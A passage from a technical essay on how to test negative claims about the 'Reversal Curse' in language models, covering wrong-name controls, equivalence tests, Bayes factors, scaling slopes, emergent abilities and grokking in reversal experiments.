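Lampinen and colleagues chose wrong answers similarly for their dataset about categories of animals and objects. Each wrong answer was true of something else in the dataset, so a model couldn't give it a low likelihood merely because it never appeared in that kind of statement.

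In another test, they trained models on invented comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", then compared the likelihood of "glon are less dangerous than femp" with that of "glon are more dangerous than femp". Both options contain the same two names in the same order, so how common each name is can't affect the result. However, this tests whether the model picks the right relation when given both names, which is easier than producing a name from its description.

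#### Shuffled pairs

The researcher can instead hold the name constant and change the description. Berglund and colleagues did this in a small experiment with prompt tuning, which trains a short sequence of input vectors placed before each prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. They trained these vectors for Llama-1 7B on 30 variations of the sentence about Daphne Barrington, then compared the model's loss on her name (its average negative log-probability) after 10 descriptions of her and after 10 descriptions of other people. If the model had linked the description to the name, the loss would have been lower after the descriptions of her, but over 10 seeds the two losses were very similar.

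This design removes the effect of how common the name is, because the same name appears on both sides. It would also detect a model that had only learned to output "Daphne Barrington" after every prompt. But the experiment covered only one fact, and the 10 seeds don't make up for that, because they all share whatever is peculiar to this name and film.

An experimenter could combine the two designs by scoring each of the 30 name-first names after each of the 30 descriptions, which gives 900 pairings, 30 of them right. They would then randomly reassign the names to the descriptions many thousands of times and count how often a random assignment has an average log-probability at least as high as the true one. Every assignment uses each name and each description once, so common names and easy prompts affect all assignments equally. This would need more scoring but no further training, and it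 would leave out the practised names.

#### The same model before fine-tuning

Comparing the right name's probability before and after fine-tuning seems more direct, but training on a name can make it likelier after any prompt.

One such case came up in the LessWrong discussion. A blogger had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on an invented fact about Tom Cruise and reported that the model could then give his name when prompted with the description. As one commenter read the results, this did not work with an invented name such as Uriah Hawthorne. A member of Berglund and colleagues' team replied that, since the blogger had trained on only one name, the model might have become more likely to say "Tom Cruise" in general. In a before-and-after comparison, that general increase would look like a success. Asking about an unrelated description would show whether the model answered "Tom Cruise" there too.

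The earlier model is still useful as part of a double comparison. The experimenter measures how much fine-tuning raised the right name's log-probability, and subtracts how much it raised a wrong name's:

(right name after − right name before) − (wrong name after − wrong name before).

Comparing the two names cancels out any difference in how common they were before training, and any general increase in likelihood that they share. The wrong name still has to come from the same training group as the right one, because otherwise the general increase may differ between them.

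### Finding evidence for no difference

No amount of data can show that a difference is exactly zero, though a mathematical proof may do so for a simplified model. *Making 'null effects' informative* recommends testing whether the difference is smaller than the smallest one that would matter, which data can show. Researchers choose this smallest effect of interest in advance. In studies of lower back pain, for example, they may use 9 mm on a 100 mm scale, because patients who improve by that much say they feel slightly better instead of the same.

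There is no agreed equivalent figure for reversal. Even a hundredfold increase from one in 40,000 hardly affects whether users will see right answers, though a doubling would be of interest when testing whether the model has made any reverse link at all. One reasonable scale is the effect of training in the forward direction. GPT-3-175B gave the right name for 96.7% of prompts about description-first facts, so its probability for those names must usually have been substantial. Even a probability of one half would be about 10 nats above the average for the reversed facts, which would make a doubling about 7% of the forward effect.

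#### Equivalence tests

Once researchers have set a smallest effect of interest, they can run an equivalence test, such as the two one-sided tests procedure that Lakens describes. They test the hypothesis that the true difference is at or above an upper bound, and the hypothesis that it is at or below a lower bound. If they can reject both, they can conclude that the difference lies between the bounds. This reverses the burden of proof in an ordinary t-test, since a small or noisy experiment will fail to show equivalence.

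The negative claim needs only the test against the upper bound, because a right name that is much less likely than a wrong one does not contradict it. Lakens calls this a test for inferiority. For an upper bound U, it calculates

t = (average of d − U) / standard error,

and with 30 facts it rejects an effect as large as U, at the 5% level, if t is below −1.70.

With a bound of twofold (U = 0.69), this test excludes a doubling in seven of the 12 runs in the table. Rounding leaves two more undecided, and the three 175B runs fail. With a bound of fivefold, every run passes except the 175B run with the large standard error. These results illustrate the method but are not a proper equivalence test, because nobody chose either bound before seeing the data. They also depend on the wrong names being a fair comparison.

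A typical run could not have passed both one-sided tests with bounds of a factor of two in each direction. Even if the average of d had been exactly zero, the run would have needed a standard error below about 0.41 nats, and none of the runs had one that small.

Lakens suggests that, where theory gives no guidance, researchers can set the bound at the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. For Experiment 1, that would be about a fivefold increase. This bound accurately reflects what the experiment could show, but it depends on the researchers' resources, and a fivefold increase would still be a clear exception to the Reversal Curse as Berglund and colleagues define it.

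#### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the data than another did. Unlike a p-value, it can provide evidence that there is no difference. But the researcher has to specify what the alternative hypothesis predicts, and the result can depend heavily on this choice.

The Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the alternative allows. In the third 1.3B run, the difference was −0.45, with a standard error of 0.56. If the alternative is that the right name is up to ten times as likely as a wrong one, with all increases in that range equally plausible on a logarithmic scale, the Bayes factor is approximately 6 in favour of no difference. If the alternative allows increases only up to twofold, the factor drops to about 2, which is very weak evidence. If it allows increases up to a thousandfold, the factor rises to about 17. The run is therefore fairly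 strong evidence against a large reverse effect but hardly any evidence against a small one. For the 175B run in which the right name was more likely, the factor is only about 2 even with the tenfold alternative.

Lakens prefers equivalence tests partly because researchers can use them without changing their whole approach to statistics. For the Reversal Curse, both methods require a researcher to say how large an effect the theory would predict before the absence of one can count as evidence.

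#### More facts rather than more prompts

The cheapest way to enlarge a reversal test is to write more prompts about the same facts, but this soon stops helping. The variance of the average of d has two parts:

variance = (variance between facts + variance between prompts / K) / n,

where K is the number of prompts per fact and n is the number of facts. Suppose the two variances in the brackets are equal. Going from 10 prompts to 100 would then reduce the standard error by only 4%, while doubling the number of facts would reduce it by 29%.

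Berglund and colleagues averaged over the 10 prompts before running their tests. Treating all 300 prompts as independent, a common error, would have made their standard errors too small. Miller found an extreme case of this in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for shared passages gave a standard error three times as large as ignoring them did.

Recent guidance makes the same point about language models' repeated answers. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library that calculates standard errors for grouped data and estimates how many test items a comparison needs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. It includes a null test that compares two samples from the same model, so any apparent difference must be noise. It also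 cites Messing (2026), who found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

The recovered standard errors also show how many facts a better experiment would need. A typical run implies a standard deviation of about 3.15 nats between facts. If that held in a larger dataset, the requirements for 80% power would be roughly these:

| Aim | Facts needed |
|---|---|
| Detect a true doubling with an ordinary t-test | 160 |
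| Exclude a doubling, if there is truly no difference | 130 |
| Show that neither name is twice as likely as the other, if there is truly no difference | 180 |

These numbers are easily affordable, since Berglund and colleagues put the cost of the OpenAI sweeps and queries for Experiments 1 and 2 at about $100 each. A fairer choice of wrong names would probably reduce the numbers further, because some of the variation between facts must come from how common the names are.

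The same dataset would also give more useful results if the researchers averaged each fact's d over all the seeds of a model and ran one test per model size. Running a separate test for every seed gives 12 weak tests. The usual correction for multiple tests, which *evalci* applies automatically, would further weaken a negative claim, because it lowers the significance threshold to prevent false discoveries and so makes a real reverse effect harder to detect. With 12 tests, the smallest p-value would have to be below about 0.004 instead of 0.05.

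## What a flat curve across model sizes shows

A reversal experiment tests models of particular sizes, so a failure does not rule out success in a larger model. To address this, researchers plot a scaling curve, which shows score against model size with the rest of the experiment kept as constant as possible. If the ability to reverse facts grew gradually with size, larger models would score higher, so a flat curve suggests that scale alone will not produce it. This is the usual argument for extending a claim from scope 2 (roughly the sizes people have tried) to scope 3 (every size).

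Berglund and colleagues use the argument this way, pointing out that their scaling plots are flat across model sizes and families. The main plot shows the average log-probability of the right name and of a random name in four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each point is an average over 30 facts and three seeds.

### The slope across four sizes

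The slopes, intervals and extrapolations below do not appear in Berglund and colleagues' paper, but readers can calculate a slope from the results of the 12 runs.

Subtracting the wrong name's average log-probability from the right name's in each run, and averaging over the three seeds, gives −0.52 nats at 350M, −0.57 at 1.3B, −0.77 at 6.7B and −0.20 at 175B. The slope of the best-fitting straight line is

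slope = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²,

where x is the base-10 logarithm of the number of parameters, y is the average difference, and x̄ and ȳ are their means. The four values of x are 8.54, 9.11, 9.83 and 11.24, so the slope is 0.485 / 4.075 = 0.12 nats for each tenfold increase in size. The scatter of the 12 runs around the line gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.13 to 0.37.

The largest model has 500 times as many parameters as the smallest, which is 2.7 tenfold increases. Over that range, the best estimate is that the log-probability of the right name rises by 0.32 nats relative to that of the wrong name, which multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 1.4. At the upper limit of the interval, the rise would be only 1.0 nat, a factor of 2.7.

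These gains are much smaller than a useful ability would require. The right name usually had a log-probability of about −10.6, roughly 10 nats short of a probability of one half. At 0.37 nats per tenfold increase in size, closing that gap would take about 27 more tenfold increases. The results therefore rule out a steady rise large enough to produce correct answers in any model that someone could build, but size could still have a small effect.

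The interval is probably too narrow because it treats the 12 runs as independent, although runs of the same size share a pretrained model. Treating each size as a single observation widens the interval to between −0.37 and 0.61. The upper limit allows a fivefold gain over the range of sizes. Even if the rise continued steadily at that rate, model size would have to increase tenfold about 16 more times for the probability to reach one half.

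The slope is more trustworthy than the individual differences in one respect. If the wrong names had an unfair advantage because some of them were practised answers, an advantage that was the same at every model size would lower all four averages equally and leave the slope unchanged. The slope would be misleading only if the advantage varied with size. For example, larger models might favour practised names more strongly, which could hide a growing link between the description and the right name.

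### Whether only the size changed

Berglund and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size by trying 20 combinations on the 350M model, then used the best combination at all four sizes. Those settings may not suit the larger models, so the curve could be flat even if a well-trained large model would do better. They set the learning rate as a multiplier through OpenAI's service, so the absolute rate may have differed between sizes, but they did not tune the multiplier for the larger models.

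The 175B model scored high in the trained order on description-first facts, which shows that the settings did not prevent it from learning. But the log-probability test used the name-first facts, on which the model's trained-order score was much lower.

One of the three 175B runs also has far lower log-probabilities for both right and wrong names than any other run. It may still have learned the facts normally, since the reported standard deviations of the trained-order scores at this size are only one or two percentage points. Without this run, the slope rises to 0.19 nats per tenfold increase in model size, with an interval of −0.09 to 0.46.

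The 175B model strongly influences the result because it is much bigger than the others. A line through the three smaller sizes alone has a slope of −0.20, so the direction of the trend depends on three runs, one of which behaved strangely.

Experiment 3, on reversing instructions, avoids the tuning problem because Berglund and colleagues tried 12 combinations of settings separately on Llama-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. None of the final models could reverse the instructions. But the largest model is only about four times the size of the smallest, and the researchers counted exact matches without comparing log-probabilities. Experiment 1 covers a wider range of sizes and uses a more sensitive score, but its settings come from the smallest model.

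### Tests on other models

Four sizes of one model family is a small sample, and no published study appears to have repeated the controlled fine-tuning test across several sizes of a 2025 or 2026 model family. Some recent models still fail, such as the Gemma 3 model that Coda-Forno and colleagues tested, but a result from a single model can't show whether failure depends on size.

The nearest equivalent, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 models, including Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, on 2,150 real facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it in its original context. The share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the smallest Gemma model to 23% in the largest. But as the models grew, a larger share of their errors came from failing to recall stored facts when asked.

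Even among stored facts, 12 of the 13 models did worse when the question reversed the order in the Wikipedia text. GPT-5, without intermediate reasoning, recalled 82.9% of facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. This gap is much smaller than in Experiment 1, but it doesn't show that scale has removed the Reversal Curse. Calderon and colleagues defined the direction by one Wikipedia passage, so, as in Experiment 2, a model's training data may also have contained the same fact in the other order. A larger training set makes this more likely, so reverse scores on real facts could improve from one generation of models to the next without any model inferring one order from the other.

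A test on small models suggests that something other than size may be the obstacle. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained transformers with 1, 6, 12 and 18 layers on both directions of many facts but only one direction of the tested facts. They represented each person with a single learned vector instead of a name made of tokens. They scored the missing directions by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the right answer's position in the model's ranking, so a perfect score is 1.

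The scores were between 0.81 and 0.98, and deeper models had no consistent advantage. This curve is also fairly flat, but at a high level. Size made little difference once the models no longer had to connect different appearances of a name. A flat curve near zero in ordinary text could mean that larger models face the same obstacle as smaller ones, and that a different way of representing names would remove it.

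### Sharp rises after flat curves

The argument from flat curves also depends on abilities improving gradually as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites an example from Ganguli and colleagues, in which accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Someone who had tested models only up to 6 billion parameters would have had little reason to expect 80% accuracy from the largest one.

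In 2022, Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and not predictable by extrapolating from the smaller models. They listed 137 examples. If reversal were an emergent ability that appeared only above 175 billion parameters, we would expect the curve to be flat up to that size.

#### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring often creates the jump. To get an exact match, a model has to produce every token of the answer correctly, so accuracy can stay near zero while the model improves on each token. Suppose an answer has five tokens, and the model gives each correct token the same probability:

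| Probability of each token | Chance of the whole answer | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1⁵ = 0.001% | −11.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5⁵ = 3.1% | −3.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9⁵ = 59% | −0.5 |

Each of the two steps up the table raises the probability per token by 0.4. The step from 0.1 to 0.5 adds only three percentage points to the chance of a correct answer, while the step from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 56. In log-probability, the first step is the larger one, with a gain of 8.0 nats compared with 2.9, so most of the progress on this scale happens while accuracy still looks flat. Generating at temperature zero, as Berglund and colleagues did, makes the jump in accuracy even sharper.

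#### Jumps in continuous scores

Schaeffer and colleagues found smooth improvement when they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of tokens that needed correcting. Berti and colleagues question whether this score measures arithmetic. If a model answers 2724 when adding 4237 and 5487, it may have only one token wrong, but its answer is 7,000 too low. They also argue that a rise from 10% to 100% is still a jump, even if a logarithmic axis makes it look gradual.

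Both sides can be right about accuracy, because it may jump while an underlying quantity rises smoothly. For a negative claim, it matters more whether a finer score would have given any warning of the jump, and in several cases it apparently would not have. Berti and colleagues cite Du and colleagues, who trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and saw abrupt improvements on two large exam-style tests even when they scored the probability of the correct choice. They also cite Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into web text and found sharp thresholds in model size and in the proportion of biographies. These thresholds appeared in the validation loss, which is a continuous score. Below the critical proportion, a model memorised almost nothing from the biographies even after seeing each fact thousands of times.

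However, such jumps may be less common than the best-known examples suggest. Sun and Wang analysed two collections of public models, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. They pooled models that differed in training as well as size, which could blur a jump that occurs at a different point in each model family.

Accuracy can also jump as training data increases. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 model on invented family relations, then put a fact about new people in the prompt and had the model complete the inverse. Accuracy was nearly flat between 20,000 and 30,000 training samples, at 35% and 38%, but reached 99% after 50,000. The model was inferring from a fact in its prompt, so this result doesn't show that reversing facts stored in its weights would improve as suddenly. When the same researchers trained models from scratch,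 reverse-order accuracy stayed far below forward-order accuracy as the data increased.

#### Lucky and unlucky runs

A jump may also depend on the random seed. In research from 2026 that Berti and colleagues describe, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small models at each of several sizes on counting and addition. Near the size at which the ability appeared, the runs split into a group that failed and a group that succeeded. The probability of success rose smoothly with size, but training one model per size could produce a sudden jump or a steady slope, depending on luck.

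A curve with three seeds per size can miss an ability that only some training runs produce. If 30% of training runs at 175 billion parameters produced a model that could reverse facts, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that all three runs failed. At the 95% confidence level, three failures in three runs rule out only success rates above 63%. The seeds in Experiment 1 also varied only the fine-tuning of a single pretrained 175B model, so they provide almost no information about whether another pretraining run would have turned out differently.

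### Curves that fall before they rise

A score can get worse as models get larger before it gets better. This is called U-shaped scaling, and it can happen when medium-sized models learn a misleading shortcut that small models are too weak to learn and large models can override. If an experiment covers only the bottom of the U, the curve looks flat or falls.

Falling curves, where larger models do worse, are not rare. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems out of 1,485 on which models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion, by 66.1% to 41.5%. Selecting the problems on which small models did better probably exaggerates this gap. The large models also improved when prompted to be brief, so at least some of the fall came from how they answered rather than what they could do.

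Something similar could happen in a reversal test. A larger model might learn the practised names more firmly and produce them after any description, which would lower its score even if it linked each description to the right name more strongly than a smaller model did.

GPT-3's four averages fall from −0.52 to −0.77 and then rise to −0.20, which fits a U-shaped curve. But the final rise of 0.56 nats is only 1.8 times its standard error, so chance could explain it. A fifth model size above 175 billion parameters would have been more informative than one between the existing four.

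An average can also be flat because some items improve while others get worse. Berti and colleagues describe this for tasks of different difficulty, where U-shaped curves on some questions and inverted-U curves on others can average out to look flat. In Experiment 1, plotting the 30 facts separately at each size would show this too.

### Counting very rare successes

Sampling many more answers can reveal progress that is too small to show up in accuracy. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, a method that keeps generating answers to a question until a set number are correct. If the model needs K attempts to produce r correct answers, its estimated success rate is r/K. A model that first succeeds on its 20,000th attempt has an estimated rate of one in 20,000, whereas a test with 100 attempts would almost certainly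 have recorded zero. The researchers set r to one or two and usually limited the method to 100,000 attempts.

They trained two series of models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. Small models that would score zero on an ordinary test turned out to have success rates of around one in 100,000, and these rates rose steadily with size. On several tasks the rise approximately followed the formula

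P = exp(−cN^−α),

where P is the success rate, N is the number of parameters, and c and α are positive constants for the task. The formula follows from an assumption that the loss on each correct token shrinks as a power of model size. Adding up the losses gives the negative log-probability of the whole answer, which therefore shrinks in the same way.

If a task follows this formula, plotting log(−log P) against log N gives a straight line that researchers can extend to larger models. Hu and colleagues used models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the 2.4B model's success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. This prediction, the best of their four, was within 0.05% of the true value. On a task of guessing films from emoji, the same approach gave a rate 19% too high.

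Their other main finding was that on five of eight tasks that required models to follow unusual patterns in the prompt, performance grew faster with model size than the formula allows. This is a bigger problem for anyone extrapolating from a flat curve. The other three tasks were too hard for the smallest models, which sometimes failed all 100,000 attempts.

Hu and colleagues considered whether these tasks accelerate because they need several steps of reasoning. They showed mathematically that if each step obeyed the formula, needing several steps would slow the growth, because the slowest-improving step eventually limits the result. They suggest instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task. A mechanism that improves quickly with size can start far behind the others and later overtake them. The evidence for this is limited, since each task had only 20 questions, the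 researchers call their own check of the explanation superficial, and they fitted the accelerating curves afterwards instead of predicting them.

### What flat log-probabilities add

An accuracy of zero can hide a thousandfold increase in the right name's probability, but a curve that is flat in log-probability excludes one.

In a reversal test, log-probabilities provide much the same information as PassUntil with far less computation. A typical right name had a probability of about one in 40,000, so sampling until it appeared would take around 40,000 attempts per prompt, or 12 million for the 300 prompts. Reading the probability takes one pass through the model for each prompt. Hu and colleagues warn that token probabilities don't generally reveal a success rate, mainly because a question can have several correct answers, but this hardly matters when the only correct answer is one invented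 name. PassUntil also assumes that guessing never succeeds, so in a reversal test it would still need a wrong name for comparison.

The flat log-probabilities also rule out much of the gradual growth that the PassUntil formula describes. With an exponent α of only 0.05, the right name's log-probability would have risen from −10.8 at 350 million parameters to −7.9 at 175 billion. That gain of 2.9 nats exceeds both the 1.0 nat that the 12 runs allow and the 1.6 nats that the more cautious interval allows.

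*Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) measures the same kind of difference in a father-and-son completion test. A new type of model still tended to prefer the wrong name, but its margin moved towards zero as pretraining continued. Counting correct answers could have missed this change. The GPT-3 curve has no comparable trend, although GPT-3 had to retrieve the name from its weights, while the father-and-son test gave both names in the prompt.

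Even log-probabilities can't reveal every improvement. Each right name has some background probability simply because it is a name that the model has learned, and a new mechanism is invisible until it adds noticeably to that background. Suppose the background stays at −10.6 nats, and a separate reversal mechanism would by itself give the right name a log-probability of −40 at 350 million parameters, improving by the PassUntil formula with an exponent of 0.2. These numbers are invented for illustration:

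| Parameters | Mechanism alone | Total with background |
|---|---|---|
| 350M | −40.0 | −10.6 |
| 6.7B | −22.2 | −10.6 |
| 175B | −11.5 | −10.3 |
| 1.75 trillion | −7.3 | −7.2 |
| 17.5 trillion | −4.6 | −4.6 |

The total barely changes over the range of model sizes that Berglund and colleagues tested, then rises by about 3 nats with the next tenfold increase in size. Their results are compatible with such a mechanism in GPT-3, though there is no evidence that one exists. At 175 billion parameters, it would have raised the right name's log-probability by only about 0.3 nats. Given the variation between facts in a typical run, detecting that gain would take about 700 facts, and no number of facts would be enough to detect it in the smaller models.

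## Trying other training setups

A model that fails to reverse facts after one kind of training might succeed with a different learning rate, more data or a longer run. A claim about ordinary next-token training in general (scope 2) therefore needs evidence of failure in many setups. Berglund and colleagues changed several parts of their training to try to help the models generalise, and none of the changes worked.

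### Changes to fine-tuning

Their search consisted mostly of hyperparameter sweeps, which repeat an experiment with many combinations of training settings. They varied the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's weights, and the batch size, the number of documents the model processes before each update. An epoch is one pass through all the training documents.

| Change | Model | Values | Result in reverse |
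|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate and batch size | GPT-3-350M | Learning-rate multipliers 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4; batch sizes 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16; 10 epochs | Near 0% for all 20 combinations |
| The same, with full fine-tuning | Llama-1 7B | Learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.00002; batch sizes 1, 4 and 16 | Near 0% for all 12 combinations |
| More data | GPT-3-350M, one run | 40,000 documents instead of 3,600 | 0.0% |
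| Prompt tuning | Llama-1 7B, 10 seeds | One fact, 50 epochs | No sign of a link from description to name |
| Instructions instead of facts | Llama-1 7B, 13B and 30B | The same learning rates as above; batch sizes 8, 32 and 128; 5 epochs, then 20 with the best settings | Between 0% and 7%, with no steady improvement |

The GPT-3 fine-tuning ran on OpenAI's service, so the Llama-1 sweep helps show that the failure was not specific to that service. The sweep also updated all of the model's weights, which rules out the explanation that fine-tuning changed too few of them.

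The researchers report near-zero reverse accuracy for every combination in the first two sweeps, not just the one they went on to use. This matters because the settings that best teach the trained order may not be the best ones for reversal. For GPT-3, they also plot accuracy in the trained order, so readers can discount any combination that taught the model very little. For Llama-1 7B, they plot only reverse accuracy. At the lowest learning rates, that model may have failed because it had hardly learned the facts.

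The log-probability test covered only one of these combinations, a batch size of 16 with a multiplier of 0.2, so any of the others could have made the right name a hundred times more likely without anyone noticing.

The search also left out some combinations of changes. For example, the researchers would have missed a setup that needed both a large model and a large dataset.

### Training from scratch

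All of these models had already been pretrained before they were trained on the new facts. To test whether the results differ when models learn the facts from the start, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography used six sentences to give the person's date of birth, city of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work. The person's name always came before these details.

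They then trained the models on reversed questions. For half of the people, the training data included questions that gave some of the attributes and asked for the name, along with the right answers. They tested the models on the same questions about the other half, whose biographies the models had read only in the forward order. The models therefore had 50,000 people to learn the pattern from, compared with the 30 in Experiment 1's both-orders group.

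There were ten types of question. Some gave only a date of birth, which could fit more than one person. The easiest gave all six attributes and asked for just the first name.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained some models on the biographies first and the questions afterwards, and others on a mix of both from the start. The biographies came in 16 versions, ranging from a single fixed text per person to five differently worded texts with the sentences shuffled. They also repeated the test with Llama and Mistral architectures, with biographies of up to 5 million people, and with models about 5.5 times the size of the smallest GPT-2.

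Reverse accuracy was near zero throughout, even on the easiest question. The first names came from a list of 400, so random guessing would be right 0.25% of the time. A score slightly above zero would therefore not be evidence of reversal. Accuracy improved only when the researchers moved the name so that some attributes came before it, which turned the question into a forward one.

The result of the positive control depended on how the biographies were written. Models trained on one fixed text per person, and then on forward questions about some of the people, answered only 9.7% of forward questions correctly for the others. With five reworded and shuffled texts per person, they answered over 96.6% correctly. The reverse failure is therefore most informative for the models trained on varied texts, because they had learned the facts in a form they could use.

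This experiment adds to Coda-Forno and colleagues' evidence that the Reversal Curse does not come from fine-tuning. It also uses tens of thousands of facts instead of 30, so a small sample can no longer explain the result.

Allen-Zhu and Li go further and conclude that generative models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period", regardless of the training method, the data or the model's size. They tested two training methods, and their largest models were hundreds of times smaller than GPT-3-175B. They argue that data this clean generally makes larger models unnecessary, but they didn't measure this. The data were also uniform, since every text described a person by the same six attributes. The results support scope 2 well but don't establish scope 3 or 4.

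The same researchers gave GPT-4 sentences from *Pride and Prejudice* and asked for the next or preceding one. It gave the next sentence correctly 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8%. Any copy of a novel has its sentences in the same order, so there is less doubt about the training data here than in Experiment 2. But recalling the previous sentence is a different task from inverting a fact, and the researchers present the result only as an illustration.

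### What a failed search is worth

Bayes' theorem gives a rough idea of how much a series of failures should change someone's mind. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that some ordinary setup produces reversal. Suppose also that, if such a setup exists, each try has a 20% chance of finding one that works. These inputs, and the others in this calculation, are illustrative and not estimates. After n independent failures, the probability that a working setup exists is

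P = (0.3 × 0.8ⁿ) / (0.3 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.7).

The term 0.3 × 0.8ⁿ is the probability that a working setup exists and all n tries missed it. The 0.7 is the probability that no such setup exists, in which case every try fails. After ten failures, 0.8¹⁰ is 0.107, so P = 0.032 / 0.732, or about 4%.

In practice, tries are rarely independent. Berglund and colleagues' 20 combinations for GPT-3-350M used the same pretrained model, facts and training objective. If any one of these prevents reversal, all 20 combinations will fail, so failures after the first few add little evidence. If ten tries overlap so much that they provide only as much evidence as three independent ones, P is 0.154 / 0.854, or about 18%.

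The result depends just as much on how good each try is:

| Chance that each try finds a working setup, if one exists | After 3 independent failures | After 10 independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27% | 20% |
| 20% | 18% | 4% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.04% |

Getting below 1% would take 17 independent failures if each try had a 20% chance, and 74 if each had a 5% chance.

Failed attempts that all try the same kind of change can lower the probability that a working setup exists only so far. Suppose this probability starts at 30%, and that if a working setup exists, there is an 80% chance that it needs different training data and that no learning rate or batch size will work with the current data. Even an unlimited number of failed sweeps over learning rate and batch size would then reduce the probability only to 0.24 / 0.94, or 26%. By this reasoning, a failure after training from scratch on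 100,000 biographies supports the negative claim much more than failures at another 20 learning rates would.

### Training for longer

A model can begin to generalise long after it has fitted its training data, which researchers call grokking. A run that stops before that point supports the claim that the model has not generalised yet, but not that it never will.

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Wang, Yue and colleagues studied this with two-hop questions, which require joining two facts. For example, a model has to work out from "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" when Barack's wife was born, without writing down her name. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities, together with many examples that joined two facts. The joined examples used 95% of the facts, and the other 5% appeared only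 on their own.

The model reached over 99% accuracy on its training data after about 14,000 updates. Up to then, its accuracy on new combinations of the facts it had practised joining had never exceeded 9.2%. An experimenter who stopped there, which would be normal practice, could have reported that such models can't join facts. But after about 50 times as many updates, accuracy on the new combinations was almost perfect.

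The model still scored zero with facts it had seen only on their own after 2 million updates, about 140 times as many as it had needed to fit the training data. On another task, comparing an attribute of two entities, models of the same design learned to handle facts they had never practised comparing, so the failure was not a general inability to use such facts.

No fixed amount of training is enough to show that a failure is permanent. Wang and colleagues found that the delay before the model generalised depended mostly on the ratio of joined examples to single facts. With 18 joined examples per fact, accuracy on new combinations reached 96.7% before the model had finished fitting its training data. More weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, also shortened the delay. Splitting each name into two tokens could lengthen it, which matters for reversal experiments because their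 names usually have several tokens.

#### What later research found

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues confirmed that a standard eight-layer model stayed at zero when tested on combining facts it had seen only singly, however long they trained it. They then tested models that pass the text through the same layers several times. These models did learn to combine such facts, but only after they had mastered new combinations of facts already used in combinations during training. The paper gives figures of about 100 epochs for fitting the training data and about 10,000 for this last stage. Stopping after 50 times the fitting period, as Wang and colleagues' first result might suggest, would have missed this stage.

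Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, kept the standard model but changed the training data. They added a second version of each single fact, padded to put it in the position of the second fact in a joined pair. They added no joined examples for the held-out facts. In a small dataset with 200 entities, accuracy on the held-out facts stayed near zero with the original data. With the added data, it rose late in a long training run and eventually reached 100%.

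The model succeeded when Venuto and Venuto used the new format for both the practised and the held-out facts, but failed when they used it only for the held-out ones. Someone changing one thing at a time could have tried only the second setup, recorded a failure and given up on the idea.

A model may score low early in training even if it already has the mechanism it needs. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) argues that extended training integrates memorised facts into a reasoning path the model has already formed.

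#### How long the reversal experiments ran

The GPT-3 models in Experiment 1 trained for 10 epochs. Lin and colleagues looked for grokking by extending training on description-first facts from 3 epochs to 20, but accuracy on their multiple-choice questions stayed close to chance. By Wang and colleagues' figures, their model took about 23 epochs to fit the training data and more than 1,000 to generalise. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because a pretrained model may fit a few thousand sentences in fewer epochs than a new model needs for 300,000 examples, but 20 epochs is still a short run for detecting grokking.

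*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) ran a longer test, training small transformers from scratch on 200 pairs of items. The training data had 140 pairs in both orders and the other 60 in only one. The models still failed on the missing order of those 60, and the paper's analysis includes the weights of a model trained for 3,000 epochs. This is much better evidence against late generalisation, though 140 pairs may be too few to teach a general rule.

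Wang and colleagues' explanation of grokking gives another reason to expect a long delay. They argue that once a model has seen enough examples that combine facts, keeping the single facts and a rule for combining them takes less storage than memorising every combination. Each forward fact has only one reverse, so a general rule for reversal would save far less. If their explanation also applies to reversal, reversal could take much longer to appear than two-hop reasoning, or the saving might be too small for it to appear at all.

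A better test would use thousands of facts in both orders and train for at least 100 times as long as the model takes to fit them. This would have been affordable with the smallest GPT-3 model. Berglund and colleagues' sweep of 20 runs totalled 200 epochs and cost roughly $100 at most, so a single run of 500 epochs would have cost around $250.

### Who searches, and when they stop

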